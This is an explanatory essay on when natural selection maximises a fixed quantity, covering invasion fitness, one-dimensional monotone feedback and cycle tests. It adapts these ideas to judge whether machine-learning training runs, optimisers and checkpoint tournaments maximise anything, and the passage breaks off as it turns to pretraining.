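# Which machine learning training setups maximise a quantity: the dimension of environmental feedback

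## When natural selection maximises a quantity

Machine learning builds programs whose behaviour comes from data or experience instead of hand-written rules. Such a program is built around a model, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. In the simplest case, the trainer defines a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs fall short of the desired ones. In each gradient step, the training program calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves them all a short way in the direction that lowers it. A long training run consists of a great many gradient steps. In reinforcement learning, the model is a policy, a rule that gives probabilities of actions or responses. Each attempt receives a reward, a number for how well it went, instead of being compared with a desired output. The gradient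 steps then make well-rewarded behaviour more probable.

We can safely describe training as maximising a quantity, such as the average reward or minus the loss, as long as the measure stays fixed. In many setups it changes, because the model's outputs help determine which data it sees next, which opponents it faces, or how a second model that scores it will change. Which setups still increase some fixed quantity throughout training, and what is that quantity? Evolutionary ecologists faced the same problem with natural selection, and they have a theorem that settles it for their case.

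### Fitness in surroundings that the population makes

Biologists who study life histories (how organisms time their growth, reproduction and death) often write that evolution maximises R0, the average number of offspring over a lifetime, or r, the rate at which a population grows. *When Does Evolution Optimize?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 1996) points out that the claim about R0 is odd, because R0 has to equal 1 in a population that neither explodes nor dies out. Individuals in such a population just replace themselves on average, so biologists were describing a fixed number as maximised.

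Metz and colleagues use notation that removes the confusion. They write fitness as ρ(X, E), the long-run average growth rate per head of type X in surroundings E. A type is a set of heritable traits. The surroundings are everything outside an individual that affects its reproduction and death, including how many members of its own species live nearby and what they are like. R0 also depends on both the type and the surroundings. It can differ between types in an empty world, but it is always 1 in the surroundings that each type creates for itself.

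The theory then runs a thought experiment. One type, the resident, fills the habitat and its population settles down, which fixes the surroundings; call them E(X). A single mutant of type Y appears. It is so rare that it leaves the surroundings as the resident made them, and its growth rate there is its invasion fitness. Metz and Geritz (2016), in *Frequency dependence 3.0*, write it as

s(Y|X) = ρ(Y, E(X)),

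which one can read as "the fitness of Y against a background of X". A resident against its own background scores zero, s(X|X) = 0, because its population is steady. If s(Y|X) is positive, the mutant has some chance of spreading, though a lone individual may still die by bad luck. If it is zero or negative, the mutant has no chance. For the question of who can replace whom, then, only the sign of s matters, and ecologists may swap in any other measure with the same sign, such as the logarithm of R0. An endpoint of evolution is a type that, once common, leaves no mutant with positive invasion fitness.

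The experiment assumes large, well-mixed populations, and the cleanest results also assume that reproduction is clonal and that each resident population settles into a single state. Sexual inheritance complicates matters near an endpoint, where individuals with one mutant and one resident gene may do better than individuals with two copies of either.

### Birds competing for nest sites

A small model from Metz and colleagues shows what feedback of this kind looks like. Birds depend on a limited number of nest sites. Each spring the survivors of the winter draw lots for the sites, and the losers drop out of the population. Every breeder raises M young, and old and young alike survive the next winter with probability p. With s sites, all of them occupied, the number of birds in the following spring is

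n = p · s · (1 + M).

Suppose there are 100 breeding sites, each breeder raises 3 young, and half of all birds survive the winter. The 100 breeders and their 300 young enter the winter, and 200 birds survive to compete for the 100 sites. A mutant that raises 4 young has a one in two chance of getting a site. If it gets one, it enters the winter with its 4 young, and on average 2.5 of the five birds survive. The mutant line therefore grows by a factor of 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 each year while it is rare.

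Once the new type has taken over, the same formula gives a spring population of 250, and the chance of getting a site has dropped to 0.4. A bird of the old type, with its 3 young, now leaves 0.4 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.8 birds for the next spring, counting itself, so the old type shrinks by a fifth each year. The growth factor of any rare type in this model is (1 + its young) divided by (1 + the resident's young). The table below lists these growth factors and adds a type with 5 young.

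| Resident (spring density) | Rare type with 3 young | Rare type with 4 young | Rare type with 5 young |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 young (200) | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 4 young (250) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 5 young (300) | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Each replacement changes the odds for every bird in the habitat, so there is feedback. Selection still steadily increases the number of young per breeder, and the density rises with it. The population's growth rate does not rise, because it returns to zero after every replacement. A bird's chance of finding a nest falls each time. Selection can therefore maximise a quantity other than fitness in the sense of growth, even while conditions get worse for every individual.

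### What counts as an optimisation principle

For birds the answer was easy to see. In general, predicting an endpoint requires finding the best type for every possible state of the surroundings, working out which surroundings each type would create, and looking for a type that is best in the surroundings it creates. An optimisation principle replaces this heavy computation with a search for the maximum of one function.

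In *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?*, Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011) call a function ψ of the traits an optimisation principle if, under any constraint, evolution arrives at the available type with the highest ψ. A constraint is a limit on which types are available. For example, perhaps no bird of a given species can raise more than four young, or perhaps birds with large broods must also have short wings.

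The "any constraint" clause rules out worthless optimisation principles. Without it, the definition would require only that ψ peak where evolution ends. Every model would then have an optimisation principle, because we could compute the endpoints by the long method and then draw any curve that peaks at them. We would learn nothing new from such a curve, and it would give the wrong answer as soon as the list of available types changed.

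The clause also does a good deal of mathematical work, through the smallest constraint that still leaves a contest, a list of just two types. If ψ must pick the winner from every pair, then

s(Y|X) > 0 exactly when ψ(Y) > ψ(X),

and every successful invasion raises ψ. It follows that ψ is unique up to relabelling. Any other principle for the same model must rank the types in the same order, as the number of young and the spring density do for the birds. Asking which quantity selection maximises is therefore asking for a ranking, and the units are a matter of taste.

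### The theorem

Metz and colleagues proved exactly when such a ranking exists. Their condition has two versions, one about traits and one about the environment, which are, surprisingly, equivalent.

For the traits, there must be a single score ψ(X) such that the sign of ρ(X, E) depends on the type only through ψ(X), and a higher score is never a disadvantage in any surroundings. For the surroundings, there must be a single number φ(E) such that the sign of ρ(X, E) depends on the surroundings only through φ(E), and raising φ(E) never harms any type. When this second condition holds, ecologists call the feedback one-dimensional and monotone. Both conditions need to hold only in surroundings that some resident can actually produce.

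The trait version restates what most people mean by being better. The version about surroundings is more useful, because one can often check it by looking at how a population affects its habitat, and it leads to an optimisation principle in a few steps. If a single number φ measures how good the surroundings are for every type, each type has a break-even level of φ above which it grows and below which it shrinks. A resident population X is steady, so the surroundings it creates must be at its own break-even level, φ(E(X)). A rare type Y introduced into those surroundings grows if φ(E(X)) is above Y's break-even level, φ(E(Y)). The type that can persist in worse surroundings therefore wins, and it then lowers φ to its own break-even level. Every replacement thus lowers φ(E(X)) and raises its negative, ψ(X) = −φ(E(X)).

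For the converse, start from an optimisation principle ψ and define the quality of the surroundings that X creates as −ψ(X). The contests between pairs, which the "any constraint" clause guarantees that ψ gets right, then deliver the one-dimensional monotone form. Both versions come together in one line:

sign ρ(X, E) = sign(ψ(X) + φ(E)).

Metz and colleagues called φ a pessimisation principle, or a *Verelendungs* principle, after the German word for immiseration. Selection eventually leaves the worst attainable environment and the type that can only just cope with it. For the birds, φ can be one divided by the spring density, and φ then falls from 1/200 to 1/250 when the mutant takes over.

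Metz and Geritz added a version that is easy to recognise in a formula. An optimisation principle exists exactly when one can write

s(Y|X) = f(Y, X) · (ψ(Y) − ψ(X)), with f always positive.

The factor f affects how fast an invasion goes, and may depend on both types in a complicated way, but it never changes which type wins. In the nest-site model, f is 1 and ψ is the logarithm of one plus the number of young. Metz and Geritz also show that in this case, if mutations are small, the direction in which selection moves the traits is everywhere the direction in which ψ increases fastest, before accounting for how the supply of mutations changes it. This direction corresponds to the average direction in which training moves a model's parameters.

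### Which quantity it is

The theorem guarantees that a maximised quantity exists but doesn't identify it, and the quantity is often not the one a biologist would guess. Rohr and Loeuille (2022), in *Effects of evolution on niche displacement and emergent population properties*, worked out the quantity for a standard model of a crowded population. A population of size N grows at a rate of r − αN per head, where r is the growth rate without crowding and α is the amount by which each additional individual reduces that rate. The population settles at N* = r/α.

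Suppose the evolving trait x affects only r. A mutant y then has invasion fitness r(y) − αN*(x), which equals r(y) − r(x). That is the required form with f = 1, so selection maximises r, and also N*, which rises and falls with it. Now let the trait affect sensitivity to crowding as well. The invasion fitness becomes r(y) − α(y)N*(x), and since r(y) = α(y)N*(y), it equals

α(y) · (N*(y) − N*(x)).

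Selection still maximises the size of the population, but r can fall in the process. In a further variant, the harm that a resident does to a mutant depends on the traits of both, as when birds with similar beaks compete for the same seeds. Crowding is then no longer a single number that applies to every individual, and the formula does not in general reduce to a difference of scores. It does in some cases. For example, if the harm is a product c(y)σ(x) of the mutant's sensitivity and the resident's impact, selection maximises r/c, though Rohr and Loeuille admit that this ratio is rarely of practical interest.

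Selection can maximise different quantities in the same organism, depending on how crowding affects it. Metz and colleagues modelled six kinds of feedback on an animal for which maturing later means more offspring per year but a greater risk of dying before maturity. When crowding raises the death rates of juveniles and adults by the same amount, selection maximises r. When it raises only adult mortality, cuts the birth rate, or delays maturity by a fixed time, selection maximises R0 as measured in an empty habitat. When it raises only juvenile mortality, or lengthens the juvenile period proportionally, selection maximises a third, less intuitive expression that comes from the break-even calculation. This is the logarithm of the birth rate minus the logarithm of the adult death rate, all divided by the age at maturity.

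### A test based on who beats whom

We can also check for an optimisation principle without finding the number that summarises the surroundings. Mats Gyllenberg and Robert Service proved that such a principle exists if the signs of invasion fitness satisfy two conditions, given mild technical assumptions (s must vary continuously in each argument, and the space of types must not be pathologically large).

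Sign antisymmetry is the condition on pairs:

s(Y|X) > 0 exactly when s(X|Y) < 0.

If Y can invade X, then X cannot come back once Y is resident. The condition fails when each type can invade the other, so that they coexist, and when neither can, so that whichever arrives first stays. The types cannot be ranked in either case. If they coexist, ψ(Y) would have to be both larger and smaller than ψ(X).

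Transitivity is the condition on triples:

if s(Y|X) ≥ 0 and s(Z|Y) ≥ 0, then s(Z|X) ≥ 0.

Given antisymmetry, this is equivalent to having no rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which Y beats X, Z beats Y, and X beats Z. ψ would have to increase three times around such a cycle and return to its starting value, which is impossible. The exact theorem also excludes "weak" cycles, in which one or two of the three contests are ties.

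Gyllenberg and colleagues stress that the test is useful in practice for ruling out an optimisation principle, because a single cycle proves that none exists, however sensible the candidates look. Proving that one exists is harder with this test, because the conditions must hold for all pairs and all triples. Passing the test does not reveal ψ either. Metz and Geritz note that constructing ψ from the signs in general takes infinitely many operations, so usable formulas have come from insight into particular models.

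For traits that lie on a line, the conditions can be checked on a plot with the resident's trait on the horizontal axis, the mutant's on the vertical axis, and shading wherever the mutant can invade. For pairs of traits, an optimisation principle requires that reflecting the plot across the diagonal swap the shaded and white regions. It also rules out cycles, which appear as a rectangle, with sides parallel to the axes, that has two opposite corners in the shaded region and the other two in the white region.

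### Why one number is not enough

The theorem requires the monotone condition. Without it, selection does not always maximise something, even when the surroundings reduce to one number.

Gyllenberg and colleagues give an example from the evolution of disease. Infected hosts transmit a disease at a rate β and die of it at a rate α, in addition to a baseline death rate d. The disease's environment is the density S of susceptible hosts. In the simplest variant, infections grow at a rate of βS − α − d per infected host. A higher S helps every strain, so the feedback is monotone, and selection minimises (α + d)/β, the density of susceptible hosts at which a strain's infections neither grow nor decline. In another variant, healthy hosts fight, and infected animals die in the fights at a rate κS², so the growth rate becomes βS − α − d − κS². The environment is still S alone, but a higher S helps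 a strain only up to a point, beyond which the added deaths from fighting outweigh the added infections. They conclude that this variant has no optimisation principle.

Suppose, for example, that κ = 1. A mild strain with β = 1 and α + d = 0.16 settles where S = 0.2. A severe strain with β = 3 and α + d = 2 settles where S = 1, provided births are frequent enough to sustain that many hosts. In the severe strain's surroundings, the mild strain's growth rate is 1 − 0.16 − 1 = −0.16. In the mild strain's surroundings, the severe strain's growth rate is 0.6 − 2 − 0.04 = −1.44. Neither can invade the other. If these are the only two strains available, evolution has two endpoints, and which one it reaches depends on history, so no function of the strains alone can predict it.

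Metz and Geritz describe a different danger of non-monotone feedback, the rock-paper-scissors cycle. Suppose a single number, such as moisture, completely describes a habitat. Moisture is 1 when type A is resident, 2 when B is and 3 when C is, and the three types respond to it as follows.

| Type | Moisture 1 (A resident) | Moisture 2 (B resident) | Moisture 3 (C resident) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | steady | shrinks | grows |
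| B | grows | steady | shrinks |
| C | shrinks | grows | steady |

B invades A, C invades B, and A invades C, so evolution can cycle forever even though every pair obeys sign antisymmetry and one number fully describes the environment. The cycle is possible because a change in that number can help one type and harm another. A rise from 1 to 2 is bad for A and good for C, while a rise from 2 to 3 is good for A and bad for C. In a monotone environment, a rise cannot have opposite effects on different types, so the break-even argument holds.

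The meaning of "dimension" has shifted, which has caused some confusion. In *The enigma of frequency-dependent selection*, Heino, Metz and Kaitala (1998) set out to sort the different things biologists mean when they say that a type's success depends on how common the types around it are. According to Metz and Geritz, the paper classified models by the structure of the feedback. Feedback was one-dimensional if the surroundings affected fitness only through a single number, regardless of the direction of that number's effect. Under the later definition, one number has to determine only the sign of fitness, not its exact value, but it must also affect every type in the same direction. Using the sign has the further advantage that it is the same for growth per year and growth per generation, whereas a feedback can be one-dimensional for the exact value of the first but not the second.

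Counting the variables in a model's description can also overstate the dimension of its feedback. *Environmental dimensionality* defines that dimension as the smallest number of regulating variables needed to write the model, which may be fewer than its builder used. In a bird example from Metz and colleagues, the losers of the nest lottery stay on without breeding, and winter survival varies from year to year. Describing the surroundings then takes two histories, one of survival and one of density. But raising more young is an advantage in all surroundings, so the number of young is still an optimisation principle. By the theorem, a single number must therefore rank the surroundings as well, even though Metz and colleagues found it impossible to write down a formula for it.

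### How rare such cases are

The people who proved these results do not think they apply often. In 1996 Metz and colleagues called the existence of an optimisation principle "a rather special property" and suspected that optimisation is common in published models because modellers, knowingly or not, build them so that it works. The journal version, *When does evolution optimize?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 2008), concludes that pure optimisation holds only when the feedback is of a particularly simple kind. Gyllenberg and colleagues describe optimisation principles as "exceptions rather than the rule" and blame their frequency in textbooks on a liking for easy mathematics. Metz and Geritz call them "exceedingly rare" in realistic models, as opposed to toy ones. Rohr and Loeuille looked for traits to fit each of their variants and found some that selection should optimise, but judged that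 the argument fails in most cases.

These are judgements about models, and nobody in this group claims to have counted species, but the mathematical reason behind them is solid. Types differ in many traits and surroundings differ in many respects, and an optimisation principle requires all these differences to fit a single ranking. A slight change to a model that has such a principle will usually destroy the principle. Optimisation arguments have nevertheless had a good record in biology. Gyllenberg and colleagues attribute this to an endpoint of evolution being the best type in its own surroundings, so a biologist who measures those surroundings in the field can often predict which type lives there, even without being able to predict that evolution would produce those surroundings.

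A model that nearly meets the condition may still behave much like one that meets it. Metz and Geritz call a model weakly frequency dependent when its invasion fitness is close to the form f(Y, X)(ψ(Y) − ψ(X)) in value, slope and curvature. If the gap is small enough and ψ is well-behaved, evolution moves almost directly uphill on ψ except near points where ψ is flat, and the endpoints for small mutations lie near the peaks of ψ. Two types may coexist for a while, which is impossible under a true optimisation principle, but further mutations almost surely bring the population back to a single type. How small the gap must be depends on the model, and Metz and Geritz give no general figure.

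## Applying the evolutionary test to a model in training

The ecological theorem is about which type can replace which, and we can ask the same question about a training run. The current model, with parameters θ, corresponds to the resident, and a variant θ′ that training might move to corresponds to the mutant. The training environment is everything outside the parameters that determines a variant's score, such as the data, the rewards, any opponents and any second model that scores the variant. We write it as E(θ) because the current model may have shaped some of it. The ecologists did not write about machine learning, so applying the theorem to training needs its own derivation.

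### The invasion score

Let J(θ′; E) be the score of the variant θ′ in the training environment E. Higher scores are better, so a loss enters with a minus sign. The invasion score is

s(θ′|θ) = J(θ′; E(θ)) − J(θ; E(θ)).

We measure how much better the variant does than the current model in the environment that the current model has created. To do this, we subtract the current model's score from the variant's. Ecologists don't need this step because a settled resident population has a growth rate of zero, whereas a model's score can be any number.

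Plain gradient training computes the slope of s at θ′ = θ and takes a short step in that direction, without trying distant variants. This slope is the update field F(θ), which we can picture as an arrow at each setting of the parameters.

We hold the environment at E(θ) while taking the slope, so F need not be the slope of J(θ; E(θ)), the score in the training log, which the current model earns in its own environment. Suppose a model has a single parameter and a variant scores θ′ − 2θ. The invasion score is θ′ − θ, so training keeps raising θ. The logged score is θ − 2θ = −θ, which keeps falling. The logged score can therefore fall while training steadily raises a fixed quantity, just as the birds raised more young while their chance of finding a nest fell.

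### Why a fixed loss counts as one-dimensional feedback

With a fixed loss L, a variant scores −L(θ′) whatever the current model is, and

s(θ′|θ) = L(θ) − L(θ′).

This has the form f · (ψ(θ′) − ψ(θ)) from the ecological theorem, with f = 1 and ψ = −L. The data never react to the model, but there is still feedback because the current model's loss sets the threshold that a variant must beat. A variant with a loss of 0.8 is an improvement when the current loss is 0.9, but is worse than the current model once training has reached 0.7. The threshold is a single number, and lowering it makes it harder for every variant to beat, so the feedback is one-dimensional and monotone.

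The same holds when the environment reacts but treats all variants alike. If J(θ′; E) = a(E)ψ(θ′) + b(E), with a positive, then b cancels in the subtraction and a becomes part of f. A harder set of questions that lowers every model's score by ten points leaves the differences between scores unchanged, and doubling every reward changes only the speed of training. The result can fail when the environment reacts in a way that favours some variants over others.

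### Three grades of maximisation

If a function ψ is an optimisation principle for training in the ecologists' strict sense, it must identify the winner of every pair of models. This includes θ and a close neighbour θ + εv, where v is any direction and ε is tiny. The neighbour's invasion score is approximately ε(F·v), and the dot product F·v is positive when v is less than 90 degrees from F. The change in ψ is approximately ε(∇ψ·v), where the gradient ∇ψ points in the direction of ψ's fastest increase.

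These two numbers must never have opposite signs. But if F and ∇ψ pointed in different directions, we could choose

v = F/|F| − ∇ψ/|∇ψ|.

F·v would then be positive and ∇ψ·v negative, so a variant would win while lowering ψ. The "any constraint" clause therefore demands that

F(θ) = f(θ)∇ψ(θ), with f positive,

wherever neither side is zero. Let us call training with such an update field *ranked*. The condition covers only close neighbours, so it is necessary for a full optimisation principle but does not guarantee one.

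Training is merely *ascending* if its update field is not a positive multiple of any gradient, but some function V, called an ascent function, still rises along every path until the path comes to rest. (Mathematicians usually work with −V, which they call a Lyapunov function.) Training is *cycling* if some paths loop and no ascent function exists. Four update fields for a model with two parameters, x and y, illustrate these grades.

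| Update field | Path of training | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| (−x, −y) | Straight to the origin | Ranked |
| (1 + x²)(−x, −y) | The same lines, at a different speed | Ranked |
| (−x − y, x − y) | Spirals into the origin | Ascending |
| (−y, x) | Circles around the origin for ever | Cycling |

In the first three, −(x² + y²) rises until training reaches the origin. In the last, it never changes. Each path there returns to its starting point, so no other function of x and y can keep rising either. Two players produce this motion if one changes x to lower the product xy and the other changes y to raise it.

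Ranked and ascending training can end in different places when a trainer limits the options, as trainers often do by freezing part of a model. Suppose y is frozen at 1 and only x can move. The highest available value of −(x² + y²) is then −1, at x = 0, and both ranked fields take x there. In the spiral, x moves by −x − 1 and comes to rest at x = −1, where the function is only −2. The function rose along every path when training was unrestricted, but maximising it gives the wrong endpoint when y is frozen.

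### What the symmetric-derivative test can miss

The usual way to check whether an update field is a gradient is to compare its cross-derivatives. If F = ∇ψ, then

∂Fᵢ/∂θⱼ = ∂Fⱼ/∂θᵢ

for every pair of parameters, because both sides are the same second derivative of ψ. If one pair differs, F is not the gradient of any function.

The field (−x, −y) passes the test because both cross-derivatives are zero. The field (1 + x²)(−x, −y) fails because the derivative of its first component with respect to y is 0, while that of its second with respect to x is −2xy. But it is a positive multiple of a gradient, and training with it maximises −(x² + y²). The circling field (−y, x) also fails, with cross-derivatives of −1 and 1, and it maximises nothing. A field that fails the test may therefore still maximise something. The published proof that a common policy update in reinforcement learning is not a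 gradient thus does not settle whether that update maximises something.

Unequal learning rates can also make an update fail the derivative test. For example, ψ = −(x² + xy + y²) has gradient (−2x − y, −x − 2y). If x learns twice as fast as y, the update becomes (−4x − 2y, −x − 2y). Its cross-derivatives, −2 and −1, are unequal, so it fails the test, but ψ still rises at every point except the peak. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, explain the general problem with a mountaineer who always climbs at right angles to the contour lines on a map, and who would take a different route to the same summit if the map were sheared. The steepest direction depends on how one measures distance, so a field can pass the derivative test under one measure and fail it under another.

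A different test answers the exact question of whether F = f∇ψ. For three parameters it uses the curl of F, a vector made from the differences between cross-derivatives. If F = f∇ψ, the curl equals ∇f × ∇ψ, which is perpendicular to ∇ψ and hence to F. This gives the Frobenius condition

F · curl F = 0.

With more parameters, every triple i, j, k must satisfy

Fᵢ(∂ⱼFₖ − ∂ₖFⱼ) + Fⱼ(∂ₖFᵢ − ∂ᵢFₖ) + Fₖ(∂ᵢFⱼ − ∂ⱼFᵢ) = 0,

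where ∂ⱼ is the derivative with respect to parameter j. Da Silva Júnior (2021), in *On the Integrability of Pfaffian Forms on ℝⁿ*, gives proofs that the condition is both necessary and sufficient for F to be a multiple of a gradient near any given point, as long as F is not zero there.

The Frobenius condition is a local test, and a field that passes it may still cycle. With only two parameters there are no triples to check, so every field passes, including the circling field. In the right half of the plane, (−y, x) equals (x² + y²) times the gradient of the angle around the origin, so training there steadily increases the angle. But a full turn leads back to the same point, where the angle would have to be 360 degrees larger. The spiral field also passes the test near every point except the origin. But lines of equal ψ would have to cross its arrows at right angles, so they would also be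 spirals that run into the origin. They would all share the value of ψ at the origin, so ψ would be the same everywhere.

With a third parameter, the test can rule out some fields. Suppose z shrinks steadily while x and y spiral, so that the field is F = (−x − y, x − y, −z). Its curl is (0, 0, 2), and F · curl F = −2z. Wherever z is not zero, this field is not a multiple of any gradient, even locally. But −(x² + y² + z²) still rises throughout training until it reaches its maximum at the origin, so training is ascending.

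*Thermodynamics Basic Principles* (2012) gives the number of such equations for n variables as n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 and calls it doubtful that n functions can satisfy so many. With 1,000 parameters there are 166,167,000 equations, of which 498,501 are independent at each point. A large model's training will therefore be ranked only if something in the setup, such as a fixed loss, makes it so.

### Cycles and ascent functions

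The circling field has no ascent function because its paths return to where they began. Charles Conley proved in the 1970s that the absence of cycles, in a slightly wider sense of the word, guarantees an ascent function.

The wider notion is necessary because paths in three or more dimensions can wander forever without settling or exactly repeating. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) calls a point chain recurrent if one can return to it by following the field for a while, making a tiny jump, following the field again, and so on, however small the permitted jumps are. The paper compares the jumps to rounding errors chosen by an adversary who wants to convince us that we are on a cycle.

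On a circular track where everything moves anticlockwise and slows to a halt at a single rest point, no path goes round twice. But a tiny nudge past the rest point starts another lap, so every point on the track is chain recurrent. No continuous function can rise along the whole lap, because the lap ends where it began. Noise in a real training run could provide such nudges.

Conley's theorem states that there is always a continuous function that changes strictly in one direction along every path outside the chain recurrent points. The function is constant on each connected group of chain recurrent points and has a different value on each group. If the only chain recurrent points are those where training is at rest, an ascent function exists for the whole of training. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) notes that the theorem holds for both continuous motion and separate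 steps. The theorem assumes a bounded space and a deterministic rule without memory, so it applies to the average course of training, not to each noisy run.

*α-Rank* (2019), which ranks agents by how they fare against one another, concludes from this theorem that every game has a quantity that learning improves, provided we accept chain recurrent sets as outcomes in place of single resting points. This is true, but the quantity may be uninformative. For the circling field on a disc, all points belong to one group, so Conley's function is the same everywhere. When paths spiral towards a loop, the function measures progress towards the loop but is constant on the loop itself, so it does not rank the models there.

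Conley's function also depends on the whole update field, so we generally can't write it down without already knowing where training leads. Like the curves that biologists could draw through known endpoints, it may fail once the set of available models changes. An ascent function is useful when we can specify it before training, as we can with a fixed loss.

### What an optimiser adds

In most training programs, the optimiser (the part that turns slopes into steps) multiplies the raw slope by a matrix called a preconditioner. The matrix may lengthen the steps of some parameters, shorten those of others, or make parameters move together. Adam, a widely used optimiser, scales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent slopes.

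Evolution has a counterpart. In the canonical equation of adaptive dynamics, which describes evolution by many small mutations, Metz and Geritz multiply the direction favoured by selection by a matrix Σ. For clonal organisms the equation is

dX/dt = N · m · Σ · G(X),

where N is the effective population size, m is the probability of a mutation per birth, and G is the slope of invasion fitness. Σ is the covariance matrix of mutational steps, which records how much mutations vary in each trait and which traits tend to change together. If no mutation alters a trait, that trait stays put however strongly selection favours a change. A frozen parameter stays put for the same reason.

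In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, Frank (2025) writes an update as Mf + b + ξ for both natural selection and optimisers, where f is the force towards better performance, M is a matrix that rescales f, b is a bias such as momentum, and ξ is noise. In natural selection, M is the covariance matrix of the population's traits, which evolution sets, while in an optimiser it is the preconditioner, which the algorithm's designer chooses.

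Both matrices determine which variation is supplied, but not what is favoured. In ranked training, these are fully separate. If F = f∇ψ, then ψ rises at the rate f∇ψ·M∇ψ, which is positive for any positive-definite M, meaning a symmetric matrix that never turns a vector by 90 degrees or more. This holds even if M changes from place to place, as *Continuous-Time Dynamics of the Difference-of-Convex Algorithm* (2026) proves for one such family of methods. Metz and Geritz similarly show that, under an optimisation principle, endpoints attract nearby populations whatever the mutation covariance, provided there is some variation in every direction.

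In ascending training, the supply of variation, here the learning rates, can decide the outcome. For example, with the field (x − 3y, 2x − 2y) and equal learning rates, training spirals into the origin, and some ascent function rises as it does. Tripling the learning rate of x changes the field to (3x − 9y, 2x − 2y), and training spirals outwards. The invasion scores are the same in both cases, so we can't predict from the slope alone where this training ends up.

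Surace and colleagues show that, away from the resting points, any field with an ascent function is an exact gradient under some measure of distance. One can therefore predict little about a system's path from the claim that it follows a gradient, unless one also specifies the measure.

Momentum adds another complication because it carries over part of the previous step. The loss can therefore rise for a while after training passes the bottom of a valley, as a ball would keep rolling up the other side. *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* includes the equation for such a ball with friction. The ball's potential plus kinetic energy never increases, even while it rolls uphill. For small steps with momentum, the corresponding quantity is the loss plus a term for the speed of the parameters.

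### Small steps and large jumps

An update field covers only small changes. Metz and Geritz note that even when an optimisation principle exists, evolution by small mutations may reach only a local peak of ψ, where every small change lowers ψ. If mutations can be of any size, evolution reaches the highest peak. Gradient training also proceeds by small changes, so it too may reach only a local peak.

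Large jumps can also create cycles that don't occur with small steps. Suppose a model has one parameter between 0 and 5, and s(θ′|θ) = sin(θ′ − θ), with angles in radians. The slope at θ′ = θ is always 1, so small steps take the parameter steadily from 0 to 5. But 2 beats 0 by 0.91, 4 beats 2 by 0.91, and 0 beats 4 by 0.76, so a trainer who could jump between these three settings would cycle through them for ever. The update field is ranked, but no optimisation principle covers all the models. Whether something is maximised therefore depends on both the scores and the size of the moves, which matters for methods that replace one whole model with another.

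### Scoring checkpoints in each other's environments

A large model has too many pairs of parameter settings to check them all, but a trainer can check a sample. Most training runs save checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters at various moments. To apply the ecological test, the trainer must also save each checkpoint's training environment, including any opponents, reward model or data that the model had generated. The trainer then scores every checkpoint in every environment. Subtracting the score of the environment's own checkpoint from each score in that environment gives a table of invasion scores.

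As an example of what to look for, suppose a variant (x′, y′) scores xy′ − x′y when the current model is (x, y), which gives the circling update field (−y, x). Let A, B and C be checkpoints spaced a third of a turn apart on a circle of radius 1.

| Current model | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| B | −0.87 | 0 | 0.87 |
| C | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |

B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. No pair in this table breaks sign antisymmetry, so the cycle appears only when all three are compared. In other cases, mutual wins or mutual losses within a single pair are enough to rule out a ranking. A later checkpoint will usually beat its near predecessor in the predecessor's environment, because training has just moved in that direction. Comparing the two again in the later checkpoint's environment is more informative.

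Twenty checkpoints give 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so random error in the scores will probably produce some false cycles. A trainer should repeat the contests in any apparent cycle with fresh samples. If a cycle of three models persists, it rules out a single maximised quantity for any set of models that includes those three. A table without cycles is evidence only about the saved checkpoints.

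A close precedent comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces fake data and a discriminator is trained to distinguish it from real data. In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) saved 20 generators and 20 discriminators from a single run on photographs of house numbers and scored every generator against every discriminator. A generator's average success rose with training, roughly in line with a standard measure of image quality. In a second run, on 70,000 drawings of apples, another standard measure had levelled off by iteration 1,300, but the generated drawings were still visibly improving, and so was a rating based on matches between generators and discriminators.

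Olsson and colleagues designed their method to measure progress, so using it to look for cycles requires two changes. First, a search for cycles should not use their summary of the matches, which gives each player a single skill rating, as in chess. This is only appropriate if the players can be ranked, which is what the ecological test is meant to check, and the averaging would hide a cycle. Second, the search should include matches between checkpoints from far apart in training. Olsson and colleagues found that the rating still worked without these matches, and omitting them saves computation, but a slow cycle may show up only there.

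### Where the analogy is weak

A population can hold several types at once, but most training runs have only one current model. If two models can each displace the other, they can't coexist in such a run, so training may move back and forth between them or to some point in between. Frank shows that the formula for an update still holds when a population shrinks to a single point. But a conflict that would be visible in a population can go unnoticed in a run with one model.

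Variation in training is also directed, whereas mutations occur without regard to their usefulness and selection removes the bad ones. A gradient step goes in a direction calculated to improve the model, and in plain training nothing checks the result before the new model replaces the old one. For example, if ψ = −x² and the learning rate is 1.1, a model at x = 1 takes a step of −2.2 and lands at x = −1.2, which lowers ψ from −1 to −1.44. The next step takes it further from the maximum, to x = 1.44. In ecology, every successful invasion raises ψ if ψ is an optimisation principle. In training, even a ranked field guarantees a rise only if the steps are small enough, and only on average if each step uses a random sample of the data.

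The environment may also lag behind the model. The ecologists let the surroundings settle before each mutant appears, but an opponent or reward model may reflect an earlier version of the model in training. E then depends on the history of training as well as on θ, and the lagging parts have to be treated as extra variables in the update field.

Finally, the theorem is about endpoints, but training often stops before reaching one, usually because the budget runs out or performance on held-out examples stops improving. An ascent function then guarantees only that the final model is higher on that function than the initial one. How much each parameter has improved depends on the optimiser. Suppose ψ = −(x² + 100y²)/2 and training starts at x = y = 1. Plain small steps shrink y a hundred times as fast as x, so a run that stops early has brought y close to its optimum of 0 but barely changed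 x. A preconditioner that evens out the two rates would leave both partway to 0.

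## Supervised training on a fixed dataset

Most of a language model's training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a large fixed collection called the corpus. For each passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss for a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that comes next, and L is the average of these losses.

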